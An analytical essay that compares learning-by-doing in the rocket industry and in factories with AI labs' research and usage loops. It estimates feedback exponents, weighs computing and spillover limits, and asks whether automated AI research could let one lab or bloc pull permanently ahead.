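The closest recent case is the rocket industry. *From Sputnik to starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) uses more than 4,400 launches to estimate an industry-wide experience curve, and finds exceptionally fast learning. But this curve combines different firms and generations of rocket, so it can't show how much any one firm gained from its own experience.

*Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry* (Su, Yang and Sweeting, 2026) studies the American launch market firm by firm. Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their launch businesses in 2006 to form United Launch Alliance (ULA). For about the next ten years, ULA was the only supplier of the government launches in the study. SpaceX won its first contract against ULA by undercutting it by 40 percent, and ULA then cut some prices by as much as a third. ULA's two older rockets, Atlas V and Delta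 IV, have since made their last government launches.

The experienced leader clearly lost its cost lead. Whether learning had anything to do with it is harder to judge, because Su and colleagues have no data on production costs. They assume a progress ratio of 0.85, taken from NASA's figures for aerospace, and they assume that half the know-how for making a rocket is lost in a year without launches.

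They do measure the effect of experience on reliability. Across 1,934 government launches worldwide, doubling the number of times a type of rocket has flown in the past two years cuts the chance of failure by about a third. In their model of the American market, the same doubling makes a typical launch worth about $25 million more to the government. The other models leave out this kind of learning, which favored ULA.

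It wasn't enough, because the new rockets were so much cheaper. At equal experience, the estimated cost of launching SpaceX's Falcon 9 was about one-eleventh that of the older rockets, or one-eighth if experience doesn't affect costs at all. At a progress ratio of 0.85, an older rocket would have needed almost 15 extra doublings of experience to make up the elevenfold difference.

The estimates also suggest why ULA might have hesitated to replace its own rockets. Su and colleagues assume that its new one, Vulcan, has the same underlying costs as Falcon 9. For a typical launch, that gives roughly:

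| Millions of dollars | Experienced Atlas V | Untried Vulcan | Experienced Vulcan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of reliability gained from experience | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Launch cost | 129 | 22 | 12 |
| Value minus cost | −29 | −22 | 88 |

The table omits the launch's basic value to the government, which is the same in each column. The untried rocket is only $7 million better than the one ULA already had. Almost all of the benefit comes later, and ULA first had to pay billions to develop Vulcan. SpaceX had no older rocket to give up. This resembles the leapfrogging theory, except that the leader mainly stood to lose a reputation for reliability, and the new rocket was slightly better from the start.

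In the model, SpaceX's entry doubles the probability that ULA will want to develop a new rocket. SpaceX nearly ran out of money before its fourth launch attempt succeeded in 2008, and it depended on NASA contracts. Without that buyer's support, it might not have overtaken ULA.

Once SpaceX was ahead, learning probably strengthened its position. It launched its own Starlink satellites on Falcon 9, which had flown 157 times in two years by the end of 2024, and that gave it experience no rival could take away by winning a government contract. Yet in 2023, ULA won 11 future launches for its Vulcan rocket, which had not yet been certified for national security missions. The average price was $3,293 per kilogram of capacity, slightly below Falcon 9's $3,317 that year.

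## Does an AI lab's research productivity behave like a learning curve?

An AI lab can gain much of its know-how without winning a customer, as SpaceX does by launching its own satellites. The lab's models write code, run experiments and interpret results for the people who build the next models. If the next models are better at research, they speed up work on the models after them, forming a research loop.

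Labs also have a usage loop, which is closer to classic learning-by-doing. A lab can use customers' questions, corrections and complaints to find where its model fails and improve it. A better model attracts more use. Because know-how comes from sales, a rival that wins a customer also gets what the lab would have learned from that customer.

It is hard to say how strong the usage loop is. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) include a version in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more data. But they find very few estimates of what labs spend on data, and they note that outside investment, not revenue, funds most of labs' spending. Customers may also matter less as a source of data than they once did. In mathematics and programming, a model can generate its own attempts at a problem and learn from whether they succeed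 (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*).

### One equation for factories and labs

A factory and both of a lab's loops fit the same equation:

dA/dt = kA^θ

Here A is the level of know-how and k sets the pace. The feedback exponent θ determines how strongly progress speeds up as know-how rises. At θ = 0, know-how grows by the same amount every month. At θ = 1, it grows by the same percentage every month, which is exponential growth. Above 1, the monthly percentage keeps rising.

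Suppose a factory spends a fixed amount s each month. If it has made Q units so far, its unit cost is c(1)·Q^(−b), so its budget pays for

dQ/dt = (s/c(1))·Q^b

units a month. The factory's θ is therefore just b, the steepness of its learning curve, which is about 0.23 at a progress ratio of 0.85. It exceeds 1 only if unit cost more than halves each time cumulative output doubles. Nothing in the last section was that steep. Even Lockheed's curve, with a progress ratio of about 0.64 after allowing for forgetting, gives an exponent of only 0.64.

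The usage loop works the same way if customers use a model in proportion to its quality. The loop's θ then exceeds 1 only if doubling the accumulated data more than doubles the model's quality.

To see how much the exponent matters, suppose the first doubling of know-how takes 4.5 months:

| θ | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 1.70 times as long | 63 years |
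| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 6.3 years |
| 1 | The same | 3.4 years |
| 1.39 | 0.76 times as long | 1.4 years |

Hiring more people or buying more chips raises k, which shortens every doubling in the table but does not change θ. So a lab can improve very quickly without being in a self-amplifying loop. Burtsev (2026) makes this point with a related model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, and adds that a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate. A steep line on a chart of AI capabilities is therefore poor evidence about θ.

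### The exponent for automated research

Economists who study research usually start from an equation like this one:

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−h)

A now stands for efficiency, the amount of AI work a lab gets from a unit of computing power. R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to added effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if they partly duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The exponent h measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. (The papers call it β, which is the discount factor here.)

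With a fixed number of human researchers, θ is 1 − h. Since h is positive, the percentage rate of progress falls over time, and keeping it constant requires more and more researchers.

Full automation changes this because the lab's output becomes its research staff. If a lab has a fixed amount of computing power C and AI does all the research, effort is R = C·A. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, goes through the substitution, which gives

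dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−h)

so θ = 1 + λ − h. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than h, meaning that the growing AI workforce more than makes up for the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Researchers usually report the ratio r = λ/h, the returns to research effort, which exceeds 1 exactly when θ does.

The size of θ depends on how we measure A. If we replaced A with its square, θ would move halfway toward 1, though it would stay on the same side. To compare a lab with a factory, we can measure the lab's level by B = A^h, which grows with completed research just as Q grows with completed units. The equation then becomes

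dB/dt ∝ B^(λ/h)

so θ = r. This makes r the lab's equivalent of b. It counts how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, and we can turn it into a progress ratio, 2^(−r). At r = 1, each doubling of cumulative research halves the computing power a given piece of AI work needs.

### How steep is a lab's curve?

If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of the first divided by the growth rate of the second. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the efficiency of AI models has risen about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading labs has grown about 2.4-fold. In logarithms that is 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07. Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates of r by Erdil and colleagues for computer chess, by Davidson and Houlden for computer vision, and by Ho and Whitfill for vision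 and language models:

| Field | Returns to research (r) | Range | Equivalent progress ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 0.56 |
| AI models, Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.48 |
| Computer vision, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.44 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.42 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.27 |
| A factory on the 85 percent curve | 0.23 | – | 0.85 |

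Every central estimate implies a curve far steeper than a factory's, and most are a little above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also finds that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. But all but one of the ranges include values below 1, and a lab at 0.8 would progress very differently from one at 1.4.

Chan and colleagues show what the higher figures would mean by averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40, h = 1.01 and θ = 1.39. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half, so a year's worth at today's pace takes five weeks. If the doublings keep getting shorter in this way, efficiency becomes infinite less than two months after that, so the equation must stop describing a real lab before then.

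A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, whereas Ord and Tadepalli assume that λ can't exceed 1. Historical growth rates determine the ratio r better than λ or h separately. If we set λ to 1 and keep the same ratio, h falls to 0.72 and θ to 1.28, so progress still accelerates, but a bit less sharply.

The data have problems too. Labs' computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and some software improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help large models much more than small ones. Crediting all of those gains to research overstates r. Most estimates, however, leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which understates r. Headcount and the number of published authors are also rough measures of effort. Tadepalli finds that knowing the true rate of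 efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether progress would accelerate, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

### While people still do some of the research

The formula θ = 1 + λ − h assumes that AI does all of the research. Until then, the tasks that only people can do limit how much the AI workforce achieves, however large it gets. Tadepalli doubts that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, and so separates efficiency from capability, the share α of research tasks that AI can perform. Unlimited AI labor would raise research effort to at most

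(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the human researchers could manage alone, where σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. At Tadepalli's central value of σ = 0.61, automating half the tasks allows at most a sixfold increase, while automating 90 percent allows one of about 370-fold. If no task can make up for another (σ = 0), the limits are only twofold and tenfold.

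Progress can therefore keep accelerating only if AI keeps taking over more tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests how long a task a model can complete, and Tadepalli uses the results to estimate the pace of automation. Each doubling of that length automates about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people. At the central estimates, automation is advancing more than three times as fast as acceleration requires, so efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck. Automation and efficiency both advanced fast enough in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability because the simulations only cover the range of published estimates.

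Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that tripling effort triples efficiency. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself without more people or chips, a 7-point gain would have to triple research effort again, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

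Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 percent. They took a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, and spread that increase over the 16 points the company's models had gained since early 2025.

Dividing the loop's actual strength by the strength it needs converts this to an exponent. Measured by accumulated research, θ is about 0.56, the same as for a factory with a progress ratio of 0.68. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true figure were twofold, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, θ would be only 0.28, so the research loop of the past two years may have had about the same exponent as an ordinary factory.

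But that is an average, and the loop is probably getting stronger. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent.

These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the research goes. A lab could automate most of its coding and still wait just as long for experiments to finish. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring labs to report a wider set of measures, including AI's share of research contributions, the pace of efficiency improvements, and how labs divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

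The last of these could be especially informative. In one version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, the extra research effort from one more index point equals γ·S, where S is the share of research spending used to run AI researchers. They put γ at roughly 0.15 to 0.3, based on a 2023 study, so a lab would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold of 15 percent. They found no public data on what labs spend on this. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, but that share could still be small.

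### How much does computing power limit the loop?

A lab needs computing power to run its AI researchers, to carry out their experiments and to train the next model. The formula for full automation counts only the first use, and Tadepalli's estimates leave out the limits from experiments and training. But experiments took about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

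To estimate how much this omission could matter, suppose that research effort depends equally on labor and experimental computing, so that doubling either one alone raises effort by 41 percent. Staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year and experimental computing about threefold, so effort has grown almost 2.7-fold a year. This lowers Tadepalli's r from 1.07 to 0.94. If the number of chips is fixed, better AI increases only the labor half of research effort, so θ falls to about 0.47.

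The equal weights are only an illustration, because nobody has good data on how well labor can replace experiments. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that software progress alone can't produce an explosion if experiments must grow as fast as the largest training runs. However, researchers can already predict some results for large models from much smaller ones, and they may get better at it.

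A better researcher may also need fewer experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* with eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The coding agent was the same in every run. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single advanced chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

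The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as that standard, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend carried over to labs' own research, each experiment would yield more, which would more than offset the limit in the calculation above. Even if the yield per experiment rose only as fast as the cost of running models fell, θ would return to 0.94.

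It may not carry over so neatly to a frontier lab's research, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, and a lab's experiments can be far larger than 40 hours on one chip. The models reach the experts' results sooner and sooner, but their progress beyond those results is much slower, with the quality of their final results doubling every 14.6 months.

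Something similar happened when METR had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the related concern that a huge AI workforce may run out of work it can usefully do at the same time.

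Training can also hold the loop back. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals

min(A, T) · T

where T is the computing power used for training. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, and after that the lab needs more chips. If real algorithms behave even partly like this, a lab with a fixed number of chips would eventually get less from its discoveries than past trends suggest.

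Better AI could also lead to more and better chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration on its own at about 50 percent, with 65 percent for a loop through chip technology and 80 percent for one through chip production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in one model. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity, in which growth becomes infinite, within six years. But chip factories take years to build, and a lab that helps design a better chip may have to share the benefit with every other lab that buys it.

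### A lab compared with a factory

The exponent measures only how know-how accumulates. To use the earlier models of competition, we also need to know where the know-how comes from and whether a rival can take it.

| | Factory | Usage loop | Research loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What adds know-how | Units made | Customers' use of the model | Research by people and AI |
| Floor or ceiling | Often a cost floor | Unknown | Ceilings on single methods; overall limit unknown |
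| What makes know-how obsolete | Staff turnover, idleness, new products | New models with different weaknesses | New methods and larger scales |
| What leaks to rivals | About 0.3 of a unit's lessons in memory chips | Little, if the lab keeps its data private | Published results, staff who leave, open models |
| Main competitive choice | Price or output | Price and access | How to divide computing power and staff |
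| Exponent (θ) | 0.07 to 0.51 at most published progress ratios | Unknown | Perhaps 0.3 to 0.6 recently; near 1 with full automation, or lower if experiments are a bottleneck |

Individual AI methods have limits, much like the cost floor on a factory's learning curve. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. If two steps of training each take half the computing power, making one of them ten times as efficient reduces the total by only 45 percent. But a lab can also find a new method. Burtsev's model allows for both limits and new methods, so a loop can amplify itself for a while, fade as one method nears its limit, and start again with the next.

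Time limits a lab more than it limits a factory. Workers can apply a lesson from one airplane to the next, but a lab may have to train a new model before it benefits from a discovery. Chan and colleagues note that training can take three months or more. Ord shows that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time if each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, however large the improvements. Growth could still be faster than exponential, so this result restricts the most extreme predictions more than the lab's progress over the next few years.

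The standard research equation also omits forgetting. A lab can store its code, data and finished models, so it is less exposed to forgetting than Lockheed was when experienced workers changed jobs, but its know-how can still go out of date. Chan and colleagues point out that small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models. If so, some of what a lab learns at one scale loses value at a larger one, much as experience with one generation of memory chips rarely helped with the next.

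Leaks between labs probably matter a lot, but I know of no estimate for labs equivalent to Irwin and Klenow's 0.3. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that freely available models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which suggests that ideas spread quickly. Burtsev shows that leaks can also change the pace of the whole field. Suppose two labs each have a loop with a strength of 0.8, where 1 is the threshold for sustained acceleration, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's improvements. Together they reach 1.1, so they can sustain acceleration that neither could alone.

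Another difference is that a factory's learning lowers the cost of its product, while a lab's research loop makes its models better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this may not improve the models as much at the work customers pay for. A lab might pull ahead in finding faster training methods, which are easy to test, while its rivals' models stay nearly as good at legal work or customer service.

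The largest difference is in how firms compete. The usage loop fits Cabral and Riordan's model and its successors fairly well, because in both, know-how comes from sales. In the research loop, a lab that loses a customer loses revenue but no research know-how, so a laggard can't catch up just by selling below cost. The research loop is closer to Athey and Schmutzler's account, in which firms pay for research directly.

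Serving customers can slow a lab's research because it takes up chips that could run AI models as researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers on the chips it has for running models, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that the models work at expert level and cost no more to run than today's. To learn faster, a lab with such models and patient investors might raise its prices and sell less, whereas a firm on a learning curve would cut its price and sell more.

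## Does automating AI research widen the gap between labs?

The leading lab's relative lead is the ratio of its level to the laggard's, and its time lead is how long the laggard needs to reach the leader's present level. Automated research can increase the relative lead manyfold without changing the time lead.

### Two labs on the same path

Suppose two labs learn nothing from each other and both follow dA/dt = A^θ. The leader starts at 4 and the laggard at 1. For any θ other than 1, the solution is

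A(t)^(1−θ) = A(0)^(1−θ) + (1−θ)·t

| θ | Relative lead at the start | At time 0.8 | At time 10 | Time lead throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.94 | 1.36 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 36 | – | 1.00 |

(In the last row, the leader's level becomes infinite at time 1.)

The time lead never changes because both labs follow the same growth path, one later than the other. At θ = 1.5, the leader's level at time 0.8 is 36 times the laggard's, but the laggard will reach the level the leader has then exactly one unit of time later.

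A leader's relative lead is the progress it makes in the time by which it is ahead. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a lab's efficiency improves about fourfold a year. At that pace, a lab four months ahead is 1.6 times as efficient as its rival. The essay considers what automation might add, from a fifth more improvement each year to ten times as much. With eightfold yearly improvement, the same four months would make the leader 2.0 times as efficient, and with fortyfold, 3.4 times.

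If the exponent is still around 0.3 to 0.6, as recent estimates suggest, the relative lead between isolated labs should be shrinking. It would start to widen only once θ passed 1. Even then, training time limits how quickly. Burtsev shows that a small lead, measured in logarithms, grows more slowly than

ln(strength of the loop) / length of the development cycle

however much research the lab does. With a strength of 1.5, where 1 is the threshold for self-amplification, and a three-month cycle, the logarithm of the lead needs at least five months to double. A lead of 1.2 would then become 1.44.

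### When discoveries leak

Labs read each other's papers, test each other's products and hire each other's staff. If s is again the spillover share, the two labs follow

dA₁/dt = A₁^θ + s·A₂^θ

dA₂/dt = A₂^θ + s·A₁^θ

At θ = 1, any spillover eventually removes the relative lead. With s = 0.3, it falls from 4 to about 2.0 by time 1 and 1.4 by time 2. Above θ = 1, the relative lead still disappears if

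s ≥ (θ − 1)/(θ + 1)

With a smaller spillover, the relative lead settles at a finite level:

| Spillover share (s) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual relative lead, θ = 1.5 | no limit | 15 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Eventual relative lead, θ = 2 | no limit | 19 | 8.9 | 3.7 | 1.8 |

A spillover of 0.3, as in memory chips, would close the gap at any θ up to 1.86. If we measure labs by accumulated research, only the highest central estimate of θ for full automation, 1.89 for language models, exceeds that. At that estimate, the leader would end up about a third ahead.

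Nobody seems to have measured s for AI labs, and automation could lower it. Hyperdimensional notes that labs offer pay packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which suggests that they value what their researchers know. A rival can't hire away an AI system that does research. As AI does more of the work, more of the know-how may be in code and models that a departing employee can't take.

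### When one lab has more chips

Both calculations give the labs equal computing power. If a lab's pace is proportional to its computing power instead, a laggard keeps a relative lead of R from growing only if it has at least

R^(θ−1)

times as much computing power as the leader. At R = 4, this means half as much for θ = 0.5, the same amount for θ = 1, and twice as much for θ = 1.5. In a self-amplifying loop, then, a laggard has to outspend the leader just to stay in proportion.

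Unequal computing power also changes the time lead. If θ = 0.5 and the laggard has half the leader's chips, the relative lead stays at 4, but the laggard needs two months to do what the leader does in one, so the leader's time lead grows by a month every month. To increase its time lead, a lab needs something its rival lacks, such as more chips or better access to money.

### Selling models or improving them

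Serving customers takes chips away from a lab's research, but the revenue can buy more chips later.

Serving customers speeds up a lab's research only if the contest lasts longer than a chip takes to pay for itself. Suppose a chip that serves customers earns enough to buy another chip in 12 months. Moving one chip from research to customers for a month gives up one chip-month of research and earns a twelfth of a new chip. If the lab cares about its total research over the next 24 months, that twelfth will contribute two chip-months, so the move is worthwhile. If only six months remain, it will contribute half a chip-month, so the lab should keep the chip on research.

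A self-amplifying loop raises that hurdle because research done now also speeds up later research. Any delay in delivery raises it too, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that labs buy computing power well before they use it. The paper's model also caps the share of a lab's chips that can usefully serve customers. A lab at the cap can put more chips into research without losing sales.

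That cap may not bind now, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply. Strong demand lets labs charge more, which shortens the payback time. It also means labs lose more revenue for each chip they withhold from customers.

The leader can probably charge more per chip because it has the better model. If it spends the extra revenue on computing power, its time lead can widen even at an exponent below 1. Cunningham and colleagues think companies' revenue is already feeding back into their research this way. Labs' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but outside investors have paid for most of their spending, so a laggard with few customers can keep up as long as investors are willing to fund it.

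### When the laggard fights, and when it gives up

The prize identity says that the laggard has more to gain from winning than the leader exactly when the two firms are jointly better off if the laggard wins. Here are some invented values for two labs racing to build the next model:

| | Leader's and laggard's values if the leader wins | If the laggard wins | Leader's prize | Laggard's prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
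| Customers see the models as near substitutes | 20 and 1 | 5 and 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Each lab has its own kind of customer | 15 and 3 | 10 and 12 | 5 | 9 |
| The winner gets everything | 100 and 0 | 0 and 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the first row, a win for the laggard brings the labs close together and starts a price war, so the leader will spend more to prevent it. In the second, both labs can do well after the laggard catches up, so the laggard spends more. If the winner gets everything, both have the same reason to spend.

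The laggard still has to consider its odds. If the prize is 8, a project that costs 2 must raise the laggard's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to be worthwhile. With a prize of 100, two points are enough. A distant laggard may therefore keep spending if it believes the first lab to automate its research will take the whole market, at least until its investors stop believing it has any chance.

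If a laggard in this position cuts its prices, the extra customers use chips that it needs for research. Releasing a model's weights, the trained numbers that let anyone run it, also pushes down the market price, but other companies supply the chips. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that the best open-weight model trails the closed leader by three points on one index and costs 60 percent as much. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that recent open-weight models can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's annualized revenue of more than $65 billion. If such models take some of that revenue, the leader can buy fewer chips.

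A lab that releases its weights also gives up revenue and helps every other laggard. Releasing them makes most sense for a company that earns its money elsewhere, such as by renting out computing power, or for a lab so far behind that it could charge little anyway.

With five labs near the frontier, this two-firm comparison is only a rough guide.

### RAND's decisive economic advantage

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), published by the American research institute RAND, presents the most detailed model of how a lead in AI could become permanent. The model is of two economic blocs, not two labs. A bloc has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself and its rival can no longer restore the balance soon enough to matter.

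The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in technology (x), deployment (z) and hardware (h), all in logarithms. When the initial advantages have faded, and hardware isn't scarce, the first two follow

dx/dt = f_x·x + b·z

dz/dt = q·x + f_z·z

Each f is the rate at which a gap feeds on itself, and is negative if the gap tends to close. The link b is what the leader learns from wider deployment, and q is how much better technology increases deployment. The gaps grow if f_x + f_z is positive, or if

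b·q > f_x·f_z

The second condition can hold even when each gap would close by itself. For example, if f_x = −0.15 and f_z = −0.2, their product is 0.03, so links of 0.2 each, whose product is 0.04, are strong enough.

When hardware limits deployment, the leader can still pull away by spending its higher income on more hardware. If m is the strength of that response and f_h is the hardware gap's own feedback, a sufficient condition when investment adjusts quickly is

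b·m > f_x·(f_h + m)

A lab that turns revenue into chips, and chips into better models, has a similar loop.

Sytsma ran thousands of 20-year simulations with randomly chosen parameters. The gaps closed in 20 to 24 percent of them, depending on the set-up. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39 to 62 percent. In the rest, the blocs were drifting apart, but the leader's income was only about 30 percent higher on average at the end. A longer head start made the eventual gap larger but hardly changed how often the gaps closed.

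These shares depend heavily on the chosen ranges, so they aren't probabilities. Sytsma draws f_x evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which means that, by assumption, technology reinforces its own lead in five eighths of the simulations. Those simulations produce 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. Sytsma also draws the links b and q evenly from 0 to 1, without data to support those ranges. In the example above, about 86 percent of draws would exceed the threshold.

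In the two-lab equation, a small relative lead grows at roughly (θ − 1) times the pace of the whole field, which gives a way to check f_x. Sytsma puts recent software progress at a doubling every six months, or 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. At that pace, Sytsma's highest f_x, 0.50, corresponds to θ = 1.36, which is within the range of estimates for full automation. A θ of 0.56, near the top of the recent estimates, would make f_x about −0.6, well below Sytsma's lowest value. The model is therefore better suited to a future in which AI does nearly all the research than to the past two years.

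It also assumes that AI can replace human labor completely, that blocs can deploy it reliably, and that the strength of each feedback stays constant. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would become very large but stay finite. The spillover calculation gives the same result for labs.

The simulations also test what happens if the follower acts against the leader once the leader's income is five times its own. A strong package of restrictions on chips, supply chains and investment prevents a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12 percent of the cases with it. Real chip controls mostly restrict the follower instead. The United States limits sales to China, whose labs are behind, and this increases the US advantage in computing power, which widens its labs' time lead.

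### Can the laggard use the leader's own model?

Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a small difference in technical skill could produce a large difference in power during a rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues add that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that rivals might threaten or attack it first to prevent this. Both arguments hold even if the leader's time lead stays constant. If being a few months ahead amounts to a very large relative lead, the leader could use those months to block its rivals.

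Amodei has argued that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could secure America's lead over China. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, doubts that it would lock in a lead. If a leading lab uses each model to build the next, a rival could wait for the third model, use it to build the fourth, and take the lead without having paid for the first three.

A version of the two-lab calculation supports this. If we measure each lab by its accumulated research, and both run the leader's model on the same number of chips, they complete the same amount of research each month. A leader at 4 and a laggard at 1 might reach 40 and 37 by each adding 36. The relative lead shrinks at any θ because the laggard no longer depends on its own, weaker model. The laggard would still need more chips or better ideas to overtake the leader.

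The leader can respond by keeping its best model to itself. If it holds each model back for three months, the laggard's research in any month equals the leader's research three months earlier, and the laggard eventually trails by about three months. If the leader held models back for longer than its existing time lead, they would be useless to the laggard, which would already have models as good.

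*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that labs already use frontier models internally before releasing them, as with Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A leader could also sell only weaker or more specialized models, or ration access to its best one. Each of these measures costs the leader revenue, and a rival could get around them by stealing the model's weights.

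A laggard can also train its model on a better model's answers, as OpenAI has accused the Chinese lab DeepSeek of doing. OpenAI makes this harder by hiding its models' full reasoning. Copying answers can cheaply bring a laggard close to the leader's level, but probably not past it. To overtake the leader, the laggard would need a model that can do original research, and Whitfill asks whether a lab has any legal or technical way to stop a customer from using such a model to build a competitor.

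Labs have less reason to pay for the next advance if leaders can't stop this, because being first is worth less. If leaders can stop it, they may take their best models off the market just when those models become most useful for research.

### How far apart the labs are

On Epoch AI's capabilities index, 7 points correspond to about a tripling of efficiency. The table shows the best public model listed for each of five companies as of late May 2026. The last column shows how much earlier another company had released a model that was at least as good.

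| Company | Best score | Points behind OpenAI | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 159.4 | – | 0 |
| Google | 156.6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 156.2 | 3.2 | 56 |
| Meta | 155.1 | 4.2 | 62 |
| Moonshot (China) | 151.6 | 7.8 | 153 |

The top four are so close that their uncertainty ranges overlap. On these scores, first place passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google in February 2026 and to OpenAI again in March. By December 3, Anthropic was first on a different index, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). During this period, Anthropic reported a steep rise in the share of its research done by AI, but no lab had visibly pulled away from the others.

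More data exist on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) averages the lag over 18 benchmarks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) covers hacking and defense.

| When | What was compared | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch's index, average | 3 months (7 points) | Epoch AI |
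| January–May 2026 | Epoch's index, average | 4 months (8 points) | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | 18 benchmarks, average | Just under 5 months | Dborin |
| September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis's progress index | 3 months | Raschka |

The rows differ partly because the researchers measured different things, so the table doesn't show a rise and then a fall. Dborin's average was almost flat over the whole period, although the lag on one popular index was shrinking. Dborin extended that trend, half in jest, and found it would reach zero around December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka found that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on a related index.

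The lag is longer in some specialized areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly on which open-weight models were about seven months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months and found it was shrinking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

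In Mozilla's data, open-weight models lag closed models by 4.4 months, and the length of tasks that closed models can complete has doubled about every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore complete tasks 1.74 times as long. If their doubling time halved and the lag stayed the same, that ratio would rise to about 3. But the open-weight models have been doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months.

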